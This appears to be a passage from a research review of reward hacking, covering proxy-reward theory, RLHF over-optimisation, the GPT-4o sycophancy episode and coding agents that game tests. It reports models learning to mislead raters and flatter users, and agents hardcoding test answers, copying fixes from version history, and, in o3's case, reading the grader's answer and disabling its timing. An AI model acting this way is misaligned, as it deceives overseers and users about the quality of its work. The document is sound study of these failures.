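A designer might hope to find a proxy that is imperfect but never misleading. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* makes this idea precise. Two rewards are a hackable pair, on a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If the first reward is the proxy and the second is the true reward, switching from π to π′ raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return.

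In the earlier house example, a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, but adding the bedroom makes it unhackable as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. This is because the one omitted room is never worth more than a room the proxy counts.

The same proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, so it earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, so it earns only 0.4 on the proxy but 1.4 on the true reward.

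The main theorem shows that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one gives every policy the same return. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Outside these two cases, the rewards weight these frequencies differently enough that some small adjustment to the policy will raise one sum and lower the other. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because both sets allow small adjustments in every direction.

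The result does not generally hold for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite environment. In that case, there is generally an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in the theorem for finite sets, which as originally stated fails if the policies' visit frequencies all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a proxy that distinguishes them must rank them either as the true reward does or in the opposite order.

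Some infinite sets of policies are safe too. If the cleaning robot must choose a single value of a that is at most 0.5, every increase in the proxy also increases the true value. Calling a proxy unhackable therefore means little without specifying the set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for example, proves that its corrected proxy is unhackable on a set of just two policies: a reference policy and the policy that scores best under that proxy.

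The definition is also strict, because a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to reach either policy. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead and earn no proxy reward. That makes the proxy hackable, but it gives little reason to worry about using the proxy to train a dishwashing agent. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of safety, but *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* acknowledges that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice.

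### Small errors and rare enormous ones

The effect of optimising a proxy depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. Suppose a grader's score is the true quality of an output plus an error, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Outputs that score 4 then have an average quality of 2 and an average error of 2, because quality and error have the same distribution. Outputs that score 8 have an average quality of 4. On average, half of any gain in score is a gain in quality, however strongly one selects for high scores.

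Now suppose that the grader is exact except for a bug that adds 100 points to one output in a million, regardless of quality. If we keep only outputs that score above 3, about one in 740 passes on merit, and fewer than one in a thousand of those that pass do so because of the bug. Their average quality is about 3.3. If we raise the threshold to 6, only about one output in a billion passes on merit, so nearly everything that passes does so because of the bug. Average quality then falls to about 0.01, almost the same as choosing at random.

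Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed errors have this effect in general. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, raising the threshold brings average quality back to what it was without selection. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising instead.

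Developers often try to limit the harm from a proxy's errors by penalising a language model for moving away from its version before this training. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), where Q(x) is the original probability of output x and P(x) is the new one. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty does not rule out failure when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model produces an output with an error above t with probability 1/t³. Raising the probability of errors above 100 from one in a million to one in a hundred adds more than 1 to the average error, for a penalty of at most about 0.09. Raising the probability of errors above 10,000 to one in 10,000 also adds more than 1, for a penalty below 0.002. By relying on rarer and larger errors, a model can get any amount of reward for almost no penalty while quality stays close to its original level, though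 training may not find such a model.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that would get an extreme score from the larger model. If a language model produced the highest-scoring of these texts in 1% of its outputs, its KL penalty would be about 13 and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

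A proxy can fail even when its error has a light tail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also gives an example in which error depends on quality. Quality is again a standard normal variable. The grader is exact when quality is above 1 or below −1, but in between it adds a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has a light tail. Yet a score above 5 is more than 10,000 times as likely to come from a middling output with a large positive error as from an output whose quality is above 5, so hard selection again brings average quality back to zero. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed. They think some kind of dependence between error and quality explains why *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) nevertheless measured falling quality under heavy optimisation.

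Whether a proxy's errors depend on quality also affects how bad the outcome can get. If they are independent, a better output is at least as likely to pass a threshold as a worse one, so selection can fail to improve average quality but cannot lower it. In the cleaning example, the robot raises its score by taking time from something the owner values, so the outcome can be worse than with no optimisation.

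### Proxies that fit ordinary behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in the behaviour they have seen. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this correlation in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

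This standard is less strict than unhackability. If the cleaning robot's base policy is a = 0.2, hacking begins only when a exceeds 0.8, where the true value drops below the base policy's 1.34. A robot at a = 0.7 has gone past the best split but still leaves the owner better off than the base policy does. The definition also excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies. Someone who rewards the exact opposite of what they want will get bad results, but it would be odd to call that hacking.

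Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how well the optimised policy does:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)]

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. D is the χ² divergence, which measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy in how often it visits each pair of situation and action. It equals the ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the base policy's, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. The new policy must not visit any pair that the base policy never visits.

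Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If the new policy's visits are on average twice as frequent as the base policy's, D is 1 and the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If they are on average five times as frequent, D is 4 and the lower bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the formula no longer guarantees any improvement.

This suggests adding a penalty for D to the proxy. The table gives the true reward in four simulated tasks, with higher numbers better. (In the tomato task, a robot that stands in a sprinkler sees every plant as watered.)

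| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in every task, and adding the penalty did better. In the pandemic task, though, the penalty recovered only a small part of the possible improvement. The results also come from the best penalty strength that Laidlaw and colleagues tried. The theorem suggests a strength, but it depends on r, which a designer who cannot measure the true reward can only guess.

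### Sudden failures in more capable agents

Three of those tasks come from an earlier paper, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). They wrote nine flawed proxies for the video game Riverraid and for simulations of traffic, a COVID-19 outbreak and blood glucose control. They trained networks of different sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward separately. The largest networks were between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

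For five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those cases, the drop was sudden, because beyond a certain size the networks adopted a different strategy.

The clearest case is a traffic simulation in which cars join a motorway from a ramp. A network controls some of the cars, and simulated human drivers control the rest. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Suppose there are 20 cars, and merging brings all of them to 28 metres per second. If one car stops on the ramp and the other 19 travel at 30, the average rises to 28.5, even though the stopped car never completes its journey.

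For smaller neural networks, average speed and journey time were nearly equivalent measures, so a designer who tested only those networks would have had little warning that the two could diverge. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector did little better than chance on at least one task.

In these experiments, the proxy and true reward were usually strongly and positively correlated within a trained network's behaviour, even where hacking occurred. A high correlation is therefore not enough to show that more optimisation is safe.

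Training time and fineness of control mattered as well as model size. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that under-penalised jerky movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

The count of five failures depends on what one considers the true goal. In the glucose task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment, on the assumption that a poorer patient might care most about cost. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, so Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure, though many patients would call it a success. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same simulator with health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritizes saving money on insulin.

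These experiments are good evidence that a proxy can work for weak agents and fail abruptly for stronger ones. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens, because the researchers designed the proxies to be flawed and used networks that were small by today's standards.

### When optimising a proxy helps

Four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies did not lower the true reward as networks grew. One of them rewarded a plane in Riverraid for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game's score, which players earn partly by shooting. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so their scores rose. (Some agents did exploit a bug that held the plane still at the start.)

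*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results in which the effect of optimising a proxy depends on whether the true goal or the proxy's error has the heavier tail. When the goal does, the highest scores mostly reflect real value and optimisation stays useful. As the error's tail grows heavier than the goal's, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves a harmful case, in which score and value are negatively correlated among the best-scoring options. These results are hard to apply because designers seldom know how heavy either tail is.

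The gap between proxy and goal can widen even while the true goal improves. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* summarises the literature as finding that this gap widens with optimisation pressure. It widens even with the harmless normal errors above. As the score rises from 4 to 8, the gap grows from 2 to 4, but quality also doubles.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show two ways an incomplete proxy can still improve matters. If the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. The person can also keep changing the proxy so that it always covers what currently matters most. At a = 0.2, a little extra time is worth twice as much on the open floor as under the furniture, so it is right to reward only the open floor until a reaches 0.5. There the two are worth the same, and the person should stop the robot or change the proxy.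 Updating the proxy works only if the robot does not waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and does not interfere with the updates.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that, under a mild condition, however little information designers can supply, some proxy leads to better outcomes than today's if they limit the agent's capabilities enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law.

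The theorem shows that a suitable limit exists, but designers still have to find it. In the cleaning example, the best split is a = 0.5, where the proxy is 0.71 and still rising. Designers can't identify this split from the inspector's scores alone, so someone has to check under the furniture.

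## Goals learned from human approval

An owner who cannot write a formula for a clean house can usually tell which of two houses is cleaner. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used such judgements instead of a hand-written reward. To write a reward for a task such as scrambling an egg, a designer would have to calculate it from the robot's sensors. Demonstrating the task instead is hard when the robot has many joints and a body quite unlike a human one.

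Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so it is impractical for a person to judge everything the agent does. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict the person's judgements and used its predictions as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons of its behaviour. The comparisons took less than an hour of one person's time, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand. A robot trained on that reward succeeded too, but they thought its backflip was much less elegant.

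### From comparisons to a policy

The first step is to collect comparisons. Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also call the clips equal or say they couldn't compare them. They typically answered in three to five seconds. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give than numerical scores in some tasks.

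The second step is to fit the reward model. It gives each clip a score, r, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first clip:

P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Suppose the reward model scores two clips of a cleaning robot at 2 and 1. The formula then gives a probability of 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, that the owner prefers the first clip. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the owner's choice. It is 0.31 if the owner preferred the first clip and 1.31 if the owner preferred the second. Gradient descent adjusts the reward model to reduce this loss over all the comparisons. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

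People sometimes press the wrong button, even when one clip is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random. The prediction above then becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.71, and no prediction can exceed 0.95.

A reward model's scores reflect how consistently people prefer one thing to another, which can differ from how much it matters. Suppose 95% of raters prefer a tidy answer to an otherwise identical untidy one, but only 60% prefer a correct answer to one with a subtle mistake, because many miss the mistake. To match these percentages, the reward model has to make tidiness worth log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 points, and correctness worth log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If the two effects add up, a tidy wrong answer scores about 2.5 points more than an untidy correct one.

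The third step is to train the policy on the reward model's scores. With language models, developers usually subtract the KL penalty, so that training maximises

expected score − λ × KL divergence from the starting model

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(score/λ) and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. For example, suppose the starting model gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them at 1 and 3. With λ = 2, the trained model gives the unusual answer 23% of the time. This rises to 45% with λ = 1 and 86% with λ = 0.5. With no penalty, the model would always give the unusual answer, which is a bad outcome if the high score was a mistake.

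Christiano and colleagues ran all three steps at once, so people kept judging the agent's latest behaviour. Their new comparisons could correct weaknesses in the reward model, which prevented the agent from exploiting them.

### When the reward model is wrong and when people are

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The true reward measures what the designers want, such as a correct answer. The human reward is the approval of people who have limited time to check the output. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that approval, usually a reward model.

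This allows two kinds of error. The reward model can give a high score to something people would reject, or people can approve of something that only looks good. Designers can tell which has happened by showing the output to the raters. If the raters reject it, the reward model was wrong. If they approve of it but a more careful check finds a fault, the raters were wrong.

The simulated robot hand that appeared to grasp an object is an example of the second error. The hand had moved between the camera and the object, and raters watching a flat video could not see the gap. Even a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have rewarded this behavior. More comparisons from the same camera would not have helped, so the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

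Developers can often catch the first error by looking at a few outputs. The second is harder to notice because, as Wen and colleagues point out, developers are also human and the same outputs can mislead them.

### How far one can optimise a reward model

Measuring how the first error grows with training would take a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, called gold scores, as the truth. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and measured how the gold score changed. Because the gold score is correct by definition, the experiment leaves out the second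 error.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold scores, measured from the starting model's average, closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

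reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The values of α and β depend on the method and the reward model. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the reward model's errors cancel it.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, so that the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, the peak comes at about 1,400 answers per question. With 60,000 answers, d is 3.16 and the gold score has fallen to 1.16, although the reward model gives the chosen answers higher scores than it did at the peak.

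Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it also predicted results for n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

Larger reward models led to better gold scores. The coefficients changed smoothly with size, so the researchers could predict the peak for a given size. In reinforcement learning, they could use the same α for every reward model and let only β vary. More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the results substantially, but going over the same ones four times made no difference.

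When Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the larger model did not exploit the reward model noticeably more. The gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was almost the same. The larger model started out better and gained less from the training.

The widely used KL penalty kept the language model closer to the starting model, but it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that model. Stopping the training early would have had the same effect. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

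### What later work has found

Some newer methods train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too. With GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted them well, though the best-of-n form of the curve fitted about equally well. Correcting for the length of answers did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

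Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the gold score depends on the number of comparisons. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the largest achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number. They assume that the true quality of answers is normally distributed, so the best of N answers is on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about any others, so the gain cannot be much larger than it would be from picking the best of those 2M.

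The best of 1,000 answers can average at most about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 5.3, so generating a thousand times as many answers raises the limit by only about 40%. The theory also implies that developers should let the KL divergence grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because further drift risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the proposed curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57.1% for a straight line. The proposed curve's advantage over the logarithm was slight here but clearer with the larger reward models. The pattern also held when the researchers added enough noise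 to change about a third of the labels. They have not yet tested it with human judgements or by training a policy, since they only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written.

### An experiment on misleading people

Gao and colleagues had no human participants in their experiment, so they could not study people's mistakes. Wen and colleagues measured whether training on a standard kind of reward makes a model better at convincing people without making it correct more often.

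In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers tried both a task-specific reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on people's choices between chatbot answers. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge them. The model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated the students' habit of writing a few easy tests.

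| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model became more accurate and its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

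*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious problems in the code for the question task. The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the examples lacked enough information to determine the answer. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right, and a model trained under these conditions has little to learn except how to sound convincing.

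Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They had also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. When they kept those changes but cut the passages short and hid them from the reward model again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage explains most of the improvement. In their rerun of the original code, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. It did not fall with the newer setup, even with the text missing, so the missing text does not fully explain that decline.

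Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, and that withholding the passage from the reward model simulates people who have no time to check a long article. The second argument has some merit, but the evaluators in the experiment had the passage, so the reward model simulated them poorly.

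The question task is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, in which developers would try to give the reward model the relevant facts. It does show that people can be misled by arguments a model learned in order to score well with a reward model. The programming result is more reliable. About a third of the problem descriptions in that study were cut short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. They did not repeat either study with people, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

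### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to please its user at the expense of honesty or good advice. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

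OpenAI first blamed focusing too much on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Its more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and training data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

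Giving user ratings more weight can make a flattering answer score higher overall than a candid one, even if each answer's individual scores stay the same. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0 and 2. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings have a weight of 0.2, the candid answer totals 0.8 and the flattering answer 0.4. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the candid answer totals 0.6 and the flattering answer 0.8.

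This looks mostly like the second kind of error, since the users who gave a thumbs-up presumably did like the answers. That error also explains why OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. The company tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but their approval was the same sort of evidence that had helped cause the problem. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the model because of the users' approval, a decision it later called wrong.

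OpenAI described this diagnosis as an early assessment. It did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the user ratings from that of the other changes, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin", mostly in metaphors, rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and increased again with later models. At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, with instructions to be playful. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

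OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" and "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers with these words. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training its use of these words grew by nearly the same proportion without the instructions as with them.

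OpenAI's explanation for the spread is that the reward made the model mention goblins more often, some of those answers became examples for later training by imitation, and the next model learned the habit from them. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 did contain many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause.

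This diagnosis is more convincing than the one for GPT-4o, because OpenAI identified a particular reward and showed that it favoured particular words. It would be stronger still if OpenAI had retrained a model without that reward and found that it didn't mention goblins. The case shows that a rewarded habit can spread to situations where nobody rewarded it. But the model may simply have learned a style, so the case doesn't show that a model which exploits one error in its reward will search for others.

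### Can written principles replace approval?

Instead of relying on human approval, designers can have a model grade answers against written principles or a rubric. They can write a rule that answers should not praise bad plans, inspect it when something goes wrong, and change it without collecting thousands of new comparisons. A judge model can also read all of a long passage that a person with three minutes could not finish.

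The GPT-4o case is mixed evidence on this point. OpenAI's published principles for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI considered agreement with the Model Spec, among other factors, when choosing its rewards. The updated model still flattered users. But the suspected cause was a reward based on user ratings, and a principle can influence training only as much as the weight of its grader allows, so the case does not show that grading against principles fails.

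A judge can also make both kinds of error, misapplying a rule or correctly applying an incomplete one. A better-worded rubric would not have fixed the question task in Wen and colleagues' experiment, for example, because a judge without the passage cannot tell whether an answer is correct. The experiments with gold reward models are less relevant here because they measured what goes wrong when a small model imitates a judge, and developers can avoid that step by using the judge directly. They would still have to worry about differences between the judge's verdicts and what they want.

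Rubrics seem most useful when a judge can check each requirement against evidence, such as whether a summary mentions a drug's side effects. They are less reliable for qualities like charm. OpenAI has not said what kind of grader rewarded the Nerdy personality, but a rubric could easily have produced the same result. If it asked for playful language, a judge could fairly give full marks to an answer with one goblin in it. OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. The joke becomes a fault only when it recurs across thousands of answers, which a judge grading one answer at a time cannot detect. OpenAI first counted the goblins because a safety researcher noticed a few and asked colleagues to include the word in a check for verbal tics.

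## Coding agents that pass tests without doing the task

Persuasive wording is less likely to influence an automatic check than a human rater or a judge model. Automatic checks suit code especially well because a computer can run it. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run commands and see the results. During training, it writes a program and earns a reward if the program passes the test cases.

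### Passing as the reward

Suppose the cleaning company wants a function that calculates the price of a job. It charges 2 euros per square metre for the first 20 square metres and 1 euro for each further one. The company supplies three test cases: 10 square metres should cost 20 euros, 20 should cost 40, and 50 should cost 70. One program applies the two rates. Another consists of a list:

- If the area is 10, return 20.
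- If the area is 20, return 40.
- If the area is 50, return 70.
- Otherwise, return 0.

Both programs pass all three tests. A customer with 30 square metres should pay 50 euros, but the second program charges nothing.

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts in training. Two apply the rates, one uses the list, and five fail. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.375. A training method that compares each attempt with this average strengthens all three passing attempts equally, by an amount proportional to 0.625. On a harder task, perhaps only one attempt in 100 would solve the problem while ten would list the answers, so about 91% of the reinforcement would go to listing answers.

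A hidden test at 30 square metres would expose the list, but it would not expose an agent that copies a finished solution, because the copy works. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training a model with many kinds of task, describes models recovering answers from files left in the training environment, which nobody had planted there as a test. In one task, the model had to repair Django, a widely used framework for building websites. It looked up the real repair in the project's version history and made the same change. In other tasks, models took the missing code from a second copy of the project. The developers removed the revealing histories and spare copies, and restored the test files before scoring in case an agent had altered them. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the makers of the Qwen models found that agents may look for another route when developers close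 one.

### Tests that reject correct work

Test cases can also be wrong. Suppose the person who wrote the third test forgot the lower rate and entered 100 euros for 50 square metres. The correct program returns 70 and fails, while a program that just lists the three expected answers passes. Training would then make the correct program less likely and the list more likely. A test can also reject a correct program by checking something the task never mentioned, such as the exact wording of an error message.

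Such mismatches turn up in established benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real bugs in open-source software and scores an agent's fix by running tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) adapted SWE-bench but discarded some tasks because the benchmark's own reference fix failed the tests, though the paper's setup may have caused the failures.

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied what models do when a test contradicts a correct program. It swapped the expected outputs of two test cases in each of 184 programming problems. For example, if the correct outputs for two inputs were 4 and 9, the tests now expected 9 and 4. The other tests stayed correct. A model wrote a program, saw one test it had failed, revised the program and repeated the process. Hidden correct tests measured whether the program worked.

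All six models did worse after revising than on their first attempt. GPT-5 often reversed a harmful change when a correct test came up next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it improved as it revised on the unaltered problems.

Chen and colleagues call all of this reward hacking, which seems too broad. For most models, the most common error was to reinterpret the problem so that the wrong test made sense. Programmers usually assume that a failed test means the program is wrong, so a model that decides it has misread the problem is making an understandable mistake. Writing the wrong answer into the program as a special case is harder to excuse, but this was relatively rare in most of the models.

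Reinforcement learning on programming problems raised the number of these errors from 229 to 855 in Qwen3 8B, a small open model. Part of the increase may have come from the trained model writing more correct programs, which it could then break. That would not explain why special cases rose from 32% of the errors to 51%. The training reward came from hidden tests, so special cases did not increase it. But the visible tests in training were presumably right, so changing the program to satisfy them was usually a good policy. This resembles the agent that learned to follow a reliable partner and kept following when the partner was wrong.

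When Chen and colleagues added problems with wrong tests to the training data, errors fell from 855 to 85. But the model became slightly worse on a separate set of problems, perhaps because it gave too little weight to correct feedback.

### How researchers detect cheating

Researchers use four main methods to measure how often agents cheat:

- **Impossible tasks.** The researchers make the tests contradict the task, so that an agent can pass only by breaking its instructions. This gives a clear result but says little about tasks with an honest solution.
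- **Hidden tests.** The researchers compare an agent's score on the tests it can see with its score on tests it cannot see. A large difference may come from cheating or from poor programming.
- **Bait.** The researchers leave an answer or another shortcut within reach and record whether the agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this with solutions and test files. Every access it records is genuine, but it misses other kinds of cheating, so its rates are lower bounds.
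- **Reading the record.** People or judge models look through what the agent wrote and did. They can notice unexpected tricks, but they can also miss them or disagree about what counts.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared some of these methods on short programming problems. A judge model recognised clear cases very well, and hidden tests added little. Judges have more difficulty with larger projects. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, judges caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on tasks from SWE-bench.

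### Telling o3 not to cheat

In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, an early study of this behaviour that concentrates on OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a faster version of a calculation. Instead, its program found and returned the answer that the grader had already computed. It also disabled a step that the grader needed to time it properly, so the program appeared almost infinitely fast.

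METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks. On one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests several possible reasons for the difference. The agent could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, which made the function easier to exploit and may have given the agent the idea. RE-Bench's tasks were also harder, and the software around the model was different.

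These rates may be too low, because cheating can go undetected. METR looked for suspicious runs by an earlier model in two ways, by searching for unusually high scores and by having another model read the record, and each method missed cases that the other caught. Of the five cases of cheating found, both methods caught the same two, only the reading caught another two, and only the score search caught the fifth.

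Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, o3 could often recognize what its users wanted. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the fast calculation fitted the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was acceptable, so knowingly going against the user's intention does not explain every case.

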